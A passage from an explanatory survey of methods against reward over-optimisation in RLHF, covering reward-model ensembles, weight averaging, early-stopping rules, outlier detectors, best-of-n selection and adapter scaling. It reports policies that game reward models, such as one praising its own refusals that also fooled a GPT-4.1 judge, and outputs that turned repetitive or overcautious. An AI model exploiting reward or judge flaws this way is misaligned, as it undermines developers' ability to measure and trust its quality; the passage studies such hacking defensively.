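A LoRA adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W, and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, A and B together contain 262,144 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a reward ensemble from five adapters, training only 1.25% of the parameters for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters can change the features as well as the final weights, so the ensemble members can differ more than heads can. But each member needs its own pass through the network, so scoring is about as slow as with five full models.

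Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary adapters gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too similar. As a policy moved away from its reference model, their disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats. After that, it barely distinguished good responses from those of over-optimised policies. The researchers therefore added a term to the reward-model training that pushes the A matrices apart. They stack the five A matrices on top of one another and favour a high value of

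nuclear norm / Frobenius norm

The nuclear norm is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, which measure its size in each independent direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, two rank-1 adapters might each have an A matrix that is a single row of unit length. If the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is 1. If the rows are at right angles, both singular values are 1, and the ratio is 2/√2, or about 1.41.

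With this term, disagreement among the members grew more gradually as the policy moved away, but that doesn't show how similar their errors were. Adapters with different A matrices respond to different directions in their input, but they can still produce similar scores.

In the test on summaries, a 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons and scored the policies. Policies trained on the mean score of the diverse adapters still over-optimised. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean eliminated the over-optimisation across four seeds. For assistant replies, Zhai and colleagues used human labels and a 3-billion-parameter gold model. This was smaller than their 7-billion-parameter proxy, but they chose it because it had been trained on more data. The penalised ensemble beat a single fully fine-tuned reward model on both tasks, but Zhai and colleagues did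 not test it against a full ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO against policies trained with three kinds of ensemble, all of which used a penalty for disagreement. These tests allow an indirect comparison.

| Ensemble | Assistant replies: AdvPO wins / losses | Summaries: AdvPO wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Five LoRA adapters | 65.5% / 19.0% | 84% / 16% |
| Three full 3B reward models | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
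| Three full 7B reward models | 29.3% / 21.9% | 60% / 33% |

The adapters did worst on both tasks, which suggests that sharing a frozen network reduces protection somewhat. The evidence is limited, because Zhang and colleagues used only 200 prompts for replies and 100 for summaries, and they reimplemented the competing adapter method themselves. Fu and Xue cite another comparison, from 2024, in which LoRA ensembles resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles of heads. Both results fit the idea that ensembles protect less when their members have more in common, but neither shows that shared errors are the reason.

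### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights into a single model. Each member still needs its own training run, but scoring takes no more compute than with a single reward model.

Averaging the members' weights works only if each weight has roughly the same role in every member. Suppose a reward model has two internal units. Unit 1 measures accuracy a, unit 2 measures length l, and their output weights are 1 and −1, so the score is a − l. In a second model, unit 1 measures length, unit 2 measures accuracy, and the output weights are −1 and 1, which also gives a − l. After averaging, both units measure (a + l)/2 and both output weights are 0, so the new model scores every response 0, even though the two original models compute the same score.

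Averaging the weights of models trained from scratch fails even if they began with the same random weights. Fine-tuning from one pretrained model keeps the members close enough to average. Ramé and colleagues also started every member with the same output layer. They made the members differ by varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other training settings, and the checkpoint from which fine-tuning began. Because the members must share pretraining, this method cannot be used with pretrain ensembles, which protected best in the tests of Eisenstein and colleagues.

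The averaged model gives only one score per response, so there is no disagreement to measure. To take the minimum score or subtract the variance, the developer would have to keep the separate members and run them all, which requires as much memory and compute as the full ensemble.

If the members' weights are close together, the weight-averaged model's score is nearly the mean of their scores. Ramé and colleagues argue that the remaining difference helps. In a simplified two-layer model, each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs scales the feature's influence by p, while averaging the weights in both layers scales it by p². A feature that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its influence when scores are averaged and 4% when weights are averaged. To test this, they flipped a quarter of the training labels. The weight-averaged model fitted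 the flipped labels less closely than a two-member ensemble did, and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

A feature that every run learns has p = 1, so it keeps its full influence. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the averaged model probably will too.

"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" averaged the weights of several reward models into one and used it to train policies to summarise Reddit posts. The gold reward came from a larger reward model with separate pretraining. It eventually collapsed, but averaging more members delayed the collapse. Ten members delayed it longer than six but didn't reach a higher peak. A policy trained with six averaged members beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was PaLM-L, a large Google model that had also labelled the training comparisons, so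 summaries that matched its biases counted as better. To save compute, the researchers limited the ordinary ensemble to two members. It did worse than two averaged members, but this doesn't show how averaging compares with a full ensemble of five.

### Expanding a reward model and merging it again

Fu and Xue's method, which first appeared in December 2025, creates the differences inside one model. They make eight copies, called experts, of a layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. One shared expert is always active and supplies 75% of the block's output. For each token, a small router chooses two, four or six of the other seven experts to supply the remaining 25%. After training the model on preferences, they average the experts' weights back into one block. The shared expert keeps its 75% share, and they fit the other seven experts' shares on 1,000 comparisons.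 An equal split would give each of the seven less than 4%.

The main test used 1.1-billion-parameter proxy reward models and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, all trained on the same human comparisons. The gold model may therefore share any of the proxies' errors that come from the labels. Training with four or six routed experts per token generally led to higher gold reward than using four-member ensembles with the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. It also did better than averaging the weights of three reward models, but the gold reward still fell after its peak.

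Results were more mixed when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the final policies. The six-expert version beat the mean ensemble 22.0% to 17.6%, with ties making up the rest, but the four-expert version lost 11.8% to 17.1%. The reward models were also weak. On a separate set of helpfulness comparisons, the single model chose the preferred reply only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 55.0% for the mean ensemble and 57.6% for the six-expert version. The methods may rank differently with better reward models.

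Fu and Xue suppose that the improvement comes from the experts' diversity, but they did not measure how much the experts or their errors differed. When they cut the shared expert's contribution to 10%, which gave the other experts far more influence, the gold reward fell late in training while the proxy reward kept rising. Diversity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

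## Early stopping and how to choose the moment

Early stopping ends a run before quality starts to fall. Developers usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training, so they can also train for too long and go back to an earlier copy. Either way, they have to identify the best checkpoint. They can't use the proxy reward for this, because it rises both before and after quality peaks. A stopping rule therefore needs other information, such as the policy's distance from the reference model, the assessments of a judge not used in training, or changes inside the reward model. Even a perfect rule only finds the highest point on the existing quality curve, much as the KL penalty did in the 2022 experiment.

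### A budget fixed in advance

The simplest rule is to stop after a set number of steps or at a set KL divergence, measured in nats. A divergence limit is safer because runs with the same settings can drift at different speeds. Without a KL penalty, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run that lasts 10% too long exceeds the intended divergence by about 21%.

To set the budget, a developer can rate a few checkpoints from a pilot run and fit the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning. Dividing that curve by d gives R/d = a − b log d, so two measurements are enough to find a and b. Suppose the gold reward has risen by 1.00 at 1 nat and by 1.31 at 4 nats. Then a is 1, b is about 0.5, and the predicted peak is at 7.4 nats. If the second measurement had been 1.25, the predicted peak would have been at 5.5 nats, and if it had been 1.37, at 11 nats.

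An error of less than 5% in one measurement can move the predicted peak by several nats. But the curve is flat near its top, so stopping at 5.5 or 11 nats instead of 7.4 would reduce the gain by only about 1% or 2%.

This holds only if quality changes smoothly. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the policy that praised its own refusals rose sharply only late in training, so a shorter pilot run would have shown little sign of the exploit. A budget also has to be remeasured whenever the reward model, the data or the policy changes.

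### A reward model kept out of training

A developer with several reward models can optimise against some of them and watch the score of another. If the policy exploits an error that the held-out model does not share, the held-out score rises more slowly or falls. The check is more sensitive if the held-out model comes from a separate pretraining run. In tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, such models revealed more than twice as much exaggeration.

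The held-out score still tends to peak too late, because it reflects true quality plus any error that the reward models share. If that shared error is growing, the score keeps rising for a while after quality has begun to fall. Even the gold model used by Eisenstein and colleagues did not register part of a decline for this reason. The peak is therefore best treated as the latest sensible moment to stop.

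Holding a model out also leaves one fewer for the ensemble. Coste and colleagues found that adding a fifth member usually made little difference, so a developer with five reward models might be better off training against four and keeping one as a check.

### Judges and people

Ratings by people or a strong judge come closer to what the developer wants to measure, but they are noisy. If people compare a checkpoint's answers with a fixed set of answers on 200 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Detecting a three-point drop between two checkpoints at two standard errors takes about 2,200 comparisons per checkpoint. Using the same prompts for both reduces this number, because an unusually hard prompt lowers both scores. But near the top of the curve, neighbouring checkpoints may differ by much less than three points, so a decline often becomes visible only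 well after the peak.

A simple way to deal with noise is to stop only after several drops in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule for a scheduler, the program that divides a pool of GPUs among many customers' training jobs. EvalStop checks each job's score on an outside evaluation after every 15% of an RLHF run. After two consecutive drops, it ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the GPUs to another customer.

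All of the jobs were simulated. The researchers generated 200 jobs at a time, 80% of them RLHF, and drew each job's quality curve from a formula. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the others, it rose until the end. The scheduler saw these curves with random noise added, and the researchers compared three kinds of rule:

| Rule | Stopped jobs that were over-optimising | Over-optimising jobs that it stopped | False alarms |
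|---|---|---|---|
| Two drops in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss has levelled off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Every RLHF job stops at a fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

A rule that stops every RLHF job has a 100% false-alarm rate among healthy RLHF jobs. The figure of 64.5% makes sense only if the healthy jobs also include the LoRA and DPO jobs, which the rule never stops. Among healthy RLHF jobs alone, EvalStop's false-alarm rate would be about 2.3% instead of 1.5%.

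The design of the simulation largely determined the ranking. The training loss levelled off at similar times in healthy and over-optimising runs, so it could not separate them well. The evaluation score was true quality plus independent noise, so the simulated policies could not exploit flaws in it. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is a replay on records of real training runs. Their results show how the rule handles noise, but not how often it would detect over-optimisation in practice.

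The rule did worse when the evaluation score was noisier. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, it caught 88.9% of the over-optimising jobs and had a false-alarm rate of 7.2%. At 0.12, it caught 69.6% and had a false-alarm rate of 14.0%. Waiting for more drops did not solve this at this checking interval, because few checks remained after the peak. A rule that required three drops stopped 57 jobs instead of 93, and one that required four stopped only two.

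Frequent checks catch a decline sooner. With a check after every 5% of training, EvalStop saved 24.1% of the planned computing time, compared with 9.9% at the usual interval and 0.7% with checks every 30%. But more checks also make it more likely that noise alone will produce two drops in a row. If quality is flat and the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and two drops in a row will occur somewhere in 52% of runs with six checks and 97% of runs with 20. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but a slowly improving run can look much the same and be stopped too early.

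### Stopping with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that needs no judge during training but requires the developer to know roughly how far the proxy reward can differ from the true one. They work with environments that have a finite number of situations and actions. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure η, a list of numbers recording how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward is a list R of the same length, and the policy's expected reward is η · R, the sum of the products of matching entries.

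The possible lists η form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. The proxy and the true reward are two directions in this space, separated by an angle θ, which is measured after removing any part of the rewards that cannot affect the ranking of policies.

Steepest-ascent training starts by moving straight along the proxy's direction. If θ is below 90°, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face. The new direction may lower the true reward even though the proxy reward still rises. Each further turn makes the path less aligned with the proxy, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training goes on.

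Suppose a policy chooses among three answers, X, Y and Z. Their proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 3 and 2. The angle between the two rewards is about 38°. The policy starts with equal probabilities and follows the steepest route:

| Point on the route | X | Y | Z | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| First edge | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
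| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first, the policy moves probability away from X, and both rewards rise. Once X has no probability left, the only way to raise the proxy reward is to move probability from Y to Z, which lowers the true reward.

The rule of Karwowski and colleagues is to stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of R

Here R is the proxy reward after the same adjustment as for the angle, and the distance is the straight-line distance between the old and new η. Dividing both sides by the length of R makes the left side the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy's direction. The condition then holds when this angle is greater than 90° − θ. The true reward's direction can be up to θ from the proxy's, on the side away from the step, so the step could be more than 90° from that direction and lower the true reward.

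In the example, sin θ is 0.62. The first stretch runs along the proxy's direction, so its cosine is 1 and training continues. The second stretch has a cosine of 0.33, which is below 0.62, so training stops at the first edge, with a true reward of 2.40 instead of 2.00.

The theorem guarantees that no true reward within the angle θ of the proxy decreases before the stopping point. If the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does on the steepest route, the stopping point is also the checkpoint with the best worst-case true reward. But the actual true reward may not be the worst case, and then the rule can stop too early. For example, if the true rewards of X, Y and Z were 0, 1 and 3, they would be only 22° from the proxy. The rule would still stop at the first edge, with a true reward of 2.20, when further training would have raised it to 3.

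### The price of caution

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks with up to 512 situations. They generated pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make the proxies. They therefore knew the angle, which a developer normally does not.

The true reward peaked and then declined in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and training settings. The stopping rule prevented this decline in every case, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of environment. In the random networks, the median loss was about 0.1%, but the largest was nearly 100%. In a grid beside a cliff, a quarter of the runs lost more than 70%. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

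About four runs in five had no decline to prevent, so stopping them early could only forgo further improvement. This helps explain why the rule lost so much improvement overall. The rule therefore suits tasks in which a decline would be much worse than a missed gain.

Karwowski and colleagues also suggest collecting more information at the stopping point. A developer could pay for expert judgements, use them to improve the proxy and continue with a smaller θ. They prove that this process reaches the best policy if the judgements keep shrinking the angle towards zero.

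### Why the angle is hard to know for a language model

The angle gives every possible response the same weight, however rarely a model writes it. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the proxy and true rewards correlate at 0.92 on the reference model's responses, but the angle between them is 147°. A developer who knew the angle could not train at all under the rule. One who relied on the correlation would assume a much smaller angle and get a false guarantee.

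With 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses, nearly all of them gibberish. The angle θ would therefore mostly measure how similarly the proxy and the true reward score gibberish. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements, but experts can rate only a tiny, unrepresentative share of the responses. If the developer's bound on θ is too small, the true reward may fall as much as it would without the rule. A bound that is too large is safe but stops training even sooner.

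The distance in the formula is also hard to measure because it depends on how often two policies would write exactly the same response, which almost never happens with long answers. Language-model training does not follow the steepest route in this space. The guarantee holds regardless, but the claim that the rule picks the best checkpoint in the worst case requires gains to shrink steadily.

### Outliers inside the reward model

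A reward model's internal features may show over-optimisation that its score doesn't. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (October 2025) describes a detector based on these features. The detector uses a reward model that compresses each response into a list of numbers, z, typically 128 or 256 numbers long, before calculating the score. Training penalises the model for keeping information that doesn't help predict which response people prefer.

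The detector records the average μ and the covariance Σ of these lists for responses from the reference model. It then measures how unusual each of the policy's responses is:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives a deviation more weight the less the reference responses vary in that direction. Suppose the reference responses have a standard deviation of 2 along one feature and 0.1 along another, unrelated feature. A response one unit from the average has a D of 0.5 if it deviates only along the first feature and 10 if it deviates only along the second. The last-layer uncertainty described in the previous section has nearly the same formula, but it measures distance from the training comparisons.

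If the reference model's lists follow a normal distribution with 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for only 1% of responses. The detector counts responses beyond that limit as outliers and tracks their share during training. In runs with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 had classed many of the outliers as reward hacking because they were repetitive, overcautious or off-topic. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features were not a reliable sign of hacking, so a developer would need the special model even just to monitor the run.

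The researchers used the detector to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than both one trained without early stopping and one trained with a KL penalty. The comparison with the penalty was reasonably fair in one respect, because the researchers had tuned its coefficient, β, by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1.

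However, they ran this comparison only on general and helpfulness prompts, not on harmlessness prompts, where a KL penalty helped most. Other results for the same model compare the ordinary policy with one trained with the special reward model. On harmlessness prompts, the ordinary policy lost 63.6% of comparisons without a KL penalty and 34.9% with one. On helpfulness prompts, its losses rose from 58.5% to 64.4% with the penalty. The test therefore supports using outliers to decide when to stop, but only for everyday requests.

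An unusual response can also be a good one, since a policy may produce outliers when it learns to solve problems the reference model could not. Over-optimisation may also occur without outliers, for example when a policy makes every answer slightly longer.

### Choosing n

In best-of-n, the developer faces the same decision when the model is in use, because a larger n means more optimisation. The example with answers A, B and C shows the rise and fall. Best-of-n returns C if any of the n draws is C, B if any draw is B and none is C, and A only if every draw is A.

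| n | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | −0.90 |

The best choice is n = 13, which gives more than twice the true reward that any KL penalty achieves in this example. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so how far the proxy overrates C doesn't matter. It can also raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n, while a KL penalty sets no such limit.

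Choosing n is easier than choosing when to stop training, because the policy stays the same and one set of ratings covers many values of n. The developer draws N responses to each test prompt, ranks them by proxy reward and has a judge rate their quality. If the developer picked n of the N at random, the response ranked k-th from the bottom would have the highest proxy reward with probability

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

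where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the quality ratings by these probabilities gives the expected quality for any n up to N.

For example, four responses in ascending order of proxy reward might have quality ratings of 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The expected quality is 0.48 for n = 1, 0.55 for n = 2, 0.45 for n = 3 and 0.30 for n = 4, so the developer would choose n = 2. A real test needs many prompts, especially to catch rare errors. With 200 prompts and N = 64, an answer as rare as C would appear only about 13 times in 12,800 draws.

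The amount of preference data also limits how large n can usefully be. With M comparisons and a share p of candidate answers, the bound of Aouad and colleagues stops rising once the divergence reaches log(1 + 2pM) nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − 1 for large n, so it reaches this point at n ≈ 5.4 × pM, or about 54,000 if pM is 10,000. Real proxies can start to do harm at a much smaller n.

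### When the judge becomes a target

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest rating is running best-of-n on checkpoints, with the judge as the reward model. Suppose the developer measures the win rates of 20 equally good checkpoints, each on its own set of 200 prompts. With a standard error of 3.5 points, the highest win rate will be about 6.6 points too high on average. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this bias, because the checkpoints then share part of the error. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts gives an estimate free of this bias.

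New prompts do not remove the judge's biases. Repeated selection favours whatever the judge overrates, even though the policy was not trained against it. If the judge overrates confident answers, the developer will tend to keep checkpoints that sound confident, and will do so again when using the same judge to choose β, the number of steps and the random seed. If quality and bias vary equally between checkpoints, and both follow normal distributions, half of the winner's apparent advantage is bias, however many prompts the developer uses.

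The effect can be large. A developer who had used GPT-4.1 to choose a checkpoint might well have picked the policy that praised its own refusals, because GPT-4.1 overrated that policy too.

The same problem can affect a detector. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also uses the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training and reports that the penalised policies produce few outliers. The penalty directly discourages outliers, so their low share is weak evidence that the policies no longer exploit the reward model. GPT-4's preference for the policies' responses is better evidence, because it was not part of the reward.

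A developer can limit the problem by deciding in advance how many checkpoints to compare, and by reserving one judge, or a group of people, for a single test of the final choice. If the chosen checkpoint fails that test and the developer picks another, the next test needs a new judge.

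## Small adapters and scaled-down weight changes

Early stopping uses a checkpoint from partway through training. A developer can also let training finish and then undo part of the change to the weights, or limit the change from the start by training only a small adapter. Developers often combine these two methods, because an adapter stores the change separately from the original weights.

### Rank, training constant and scale

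A LoRA adapter on the policy works like the reward-model adapters of Zhai and colleagues. Each adapted layer combines the frozen weights W with the trained matrices A and B:

W + s × (α / rank) × BA

An adapter's rank is the number of rows in A, so an adapter of rank 8 can respond to only eight directions in the layer's input. The rank limits the shape of the weight change but not its size, because the numbers in A and B can grow.

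The constant α is fixed before training. At a given learning rate, a larger α makes each update change the policy more. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used a rank of 8 and an α of 64, so their adapter's output was multiplied by 8. With α = 1, the default in the LoRA code, the multiplier was 1/8 and the policy's win rate was about 6 points lower. α doesn't cap the final change, because longer training could make up for a small α.

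The adapter scale s is 1 during training, and the developer can lower it afterwards. At s = 0 the policy is the original model. The scale applies to the product BA, so a developer who multiplies both A and B by 0.5 keeps a quarter of the change instead of half. Scaling also works without an adapter, because the change from ordinary fine-tuning is the new weights minus the old ones.

### Scaling as a penalty on the weights

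Lowering s gives the weights that a certain penalty would have chosen. Suppose a developer wants weights w that stay close to the trained weights but also pays a price c for distance from the base weights:

minimise |w − w_trained|² + c |w − w_base|²

The derivative is zero when

(w − w_trained) + c (w − w_base) = 0

which gives

w = w_base + (w_trained − w_base) / (1 + c)

The scale is therefore s = 1/(1 + c). The developer keeps half of the learned change when c = 1 and three quarters of it when c = 1/3.

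Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, derive the same formula from the training loss. Near a minimum, the loss rises roughly as (w − w_trained)ᵀ H (w − w_trained), where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. If the penalty also measures distance using H, H cancels and s is again 1/(1 + c).

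They describe this as ordinary L2 regularisation, but the equivalence holds only for a penalty weighted by H. A plain penalty on squared distance would keep a share h/(h + c) of the change along a direction with curvature h. At c = 1, that is 90% where h is 9 and 10% where h is 1/9, while scaling keeps 50% in both directions. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but an over-optimising policy is usually still gaining proxy reward. The formula therefore helps interpret s but does not guarantee quality.

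### Half the weights, not half the behaviour

In the three-answer example, C is the rare bad answer that the reward model overrates. Suppose the policy has one adjustable weight per answer and adds it to the logarithm of that answer's probability before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Training to the optimum at β = 0.5 sets the weights to 0, 2 and 8. Halving them gives 0, 1 and 4, the optimal weights at β = 1.

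| Scale s | Equivalent β | Probability of B, good | Probability of C, bad | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.376 | 0.506 | −0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.549 | 0.165 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.520 | 0.035 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.412 | 0.006 | 0.40 |
| 0 | none | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.30 |

Halving the weight change removes 93% of the increase in C and makes B more likely than at full scale. For this tiny policy, scaling has exactly the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, without a second training run.

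Real networks have many layers, and the effects of changes in different layers multiply. Suppose an exploit needs one layer to pass on a signal and a later layer to act on it. If training created both steps, halving the weight change halves both the signal and the later layer's response to it, which leaves about a quarter of the effect. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) makes the more general point that averaging the weights of two networks is not the same as averaging the functions they compute.

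The two networks need a shared starting point, as do the averaged reward models of Ramé and colleagues. *Agentic-VLA* (2026) mixes the weights of robot policies only if they come from the same pretrained model. It then trains the mixture further, which can correct a poor mix. With adapter scaling, one of the two networks is the starting model, so the main risk is that training has moved the other too far from it.

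Scaling down the weight change improves on both the trained policy and the original model only if the harm shrinks faster than the benefit. Suppose that at scale s, the change adds a × s to quality through real improvements and subtracts b × s through exploits. The net effect is then (a − b) × s, and the best scale is either 0 or 1. If the harm is b × s² instead, quality peaks at s = a/(2b). It would take experiments to find out whether real exploits behave like this.

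### The test on image generators

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) tested scaled-down weight changes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 steps per image, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Their method, DRaFT, trains an adapter without reinforcement learning. The reward models are differentiable, so the software can calculate how each adapter weight affects the score and adjust that weight directly. On one aesthetic score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning method.

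The rewards included an aesthetic classifier that rates images from 1 to 10, PickScore, and a similar reward model, Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2). With rank-8 adapters and 45 prompts naming common animals, training on the aesthetic reward first improved the images and then made them nearly identical. A model trained on several rewards at once sometimes drew detailed pictures when the prompt asked for simple ones. Another model, rewarded for images that were hard to compress, drew an octopus with more than eight arms. A small adapter alone therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

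Two remedies aimed at the lack of variety also failed. The images still collapsed when Clark and colleagues randomly disabled 95% of the units in part of the aesthetic classifier. Adding a reward for differences between images made them varied but overly stylised. The researchers also used weight decay, which pulls an adapter's weights towards zero and so the policy towards the original model. It improved the results slightly but did not prevent the collapse.

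Most of the gain in a reward model's score was specific to that model. Training on HPSv2 raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth as much. Some of this gap may reflect legitimate differences between the preferences that the two reward models measure.

Clark and colleagues used this kind of transfer to compare three defences: lower adapter scales, earlier checkpoints and separate models trained with different KL penalties. They trained on HPSv2, used PickScore as a rough check on whether the improvement was real, and found scaling the most effective. For their final model, trained on a weighted sum of all three rewards, they chose s = 0.75, which corresponds to c = 1/3.

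The check was fairly weak because HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from the same pretrained image-and-text model, so they may share errors, like the members of a finetune ensemble. The comparison may also have put the KL penalty at a disadvantage, because the researchers measured the divergence only at the last of the 50 steps. In a separate test, the adapter had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially, so the penalty missed much of what the adapter did.

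### Reward against diversity

Jena and colleagues compared scaling against KL penalties on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, training each model on PickScore and on HPSv2. They again found a severe loss of variety even with adapters. To measure it, they generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared the images' features with those of images from the original model.

One of their measures, the Fréchet inception distance, compares both the average features and how they vary. Another, recall, estimates how much of the original model's range the trained model still covers. Both penalise a model for moving to a new style, even if its images remain varied. The researchers therefore added a spectral distance, which compares only the amount of variation:

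distance = Σ (λᵢ − λᵢ′)²

Here λᵢ and λᵢ′ are the variances of the two models' features along their main directions, in order of size. If the original model's variances are 4 and 1, a model with a new style but the same variances has a distance of 0, and a model whose larger variance has shrunk to 1 has a distance of 9.

Neither scaling nor the KL penalty was consistently better. Scaling tended to keep more diversity at a given reward for models trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty seemed to do better for those trained on HPSv2. Scaling did well on the Fréchet distance but poorly on recall and spectral distance, especially with SDXL. Clark and colleagues had preferred scaling for a model trained on HPSv2, but they measured transfer to another reward model, so the two results need not conflict.

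Scaling took much less compute to tune, because a developer can try every value of s on one trained adapter, while each KL coefficient required a new training run of 32 GPU-hours. A good coefficient for one model could also be useless for another. On PickScore, SDXL produced its best images at a coefficient of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

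Jena and colleagues object that both defences restrain useful and harmful changes alike. An image generator sets the broad composition in its early steps, where most of the variety is lost, and adds detail in the later ones, where much of the improvement in style occurs. Lowering s weakens the adapter at every step, so it recovers variety but loses some of the improvement in style. It also pulls the images back towards the original model's style even when people prefer the new one.

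Their alternative, annealed importance guidance, mixes the two models' predictions at each step:

prediction = γ × original model + (1 − γ) × trained model

The weight γ starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the last step, so the original model determines the composition and the trained model finishes the picture. For models trained on PickScore, this schedule kept more diversity at a given reward than scaling or a KL penalty, but its advantage on HPSv2 was smaller. In a test with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred its images to those of the unrestrained model for both diversity and quality, but they did not compare its images with those produced by scaling.

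These comparisons used the same reward the models had trained on, so a better balance of reward and diversity doesn't prove that the images improved. The method also works only if the original composition can lead to a good picture. The researchers saw little improvement in how well images matched their prompts, for example in the number or position of objects.

Later work on training also treats the steps differently. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DRaFT and many reinforcement learning methods for image generators fit one formula. At each step, training moves the model's output towards the reference model's output plus a correction that raises the reward. The methods differ in how they estimate the correction and how strongly they apply it at each step. Estimates that use the reward's gradient can be badly biased at the noisiest steps, while estimates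 from sampled rewards become less precise as the noise falls. By accounting for this, the researchers scored 0.97 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, with about a fifth of an earlier method's estimated training compute. This supports the claim that steps need different treatment, but it concerns efficient training more than over-optimisation.

### Adapters on language models

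Both direct tests of adapter scale used image generators from 2022 and 2023. Jena and colleagues' objection about early and late steps doesn't directly apply to language models, which don't build an answer through repeated denoising. The evidence on language models addresses two related questions, whether training only an adapter reduces over-optimisation and what happens when a developer moves all the weights part of the way back towards their starting values.

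Sun and colleagues addressed the first question by training LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, with PPO. Their rank-8 adapters changed only the attention layers and contained about 0.2% of the model's parameters. A panel of language models compared the policy's answers to 805 instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers. The researchers also had the policies write biographies of 183 people and checked what share of the stated facts was correct.

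| Training | KL penalty | Win rate | Tokens per biography | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 37.0% | 121 | 39.7% |
| All weights | Yes | 46.7% | 248 | 34.5% |
| Adapter | Yes | 47.5% | 171 | 39.4% |
| Adapter | No | 48.2% | 218 | 38.4% |

Removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the adapter itself acts as a restraint. The results on factual accuracy fit this idea. The policy trained with an adapter and no KL penalty wrote nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned one, yet more of its facts were correct, so shorter answers can't easily explain the whole difference.

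However, the researchers lacked the resources to train all the weights without a KL penalty, which is the comparison needed to test the idea. They therefore don't know whether that would have done any worse. The fully trained policy was an existing model that its developers had trained for fewer steps. The researchers also kept the rank at 8, so their results don't show whether a smaller adapter protects better than a larger one.

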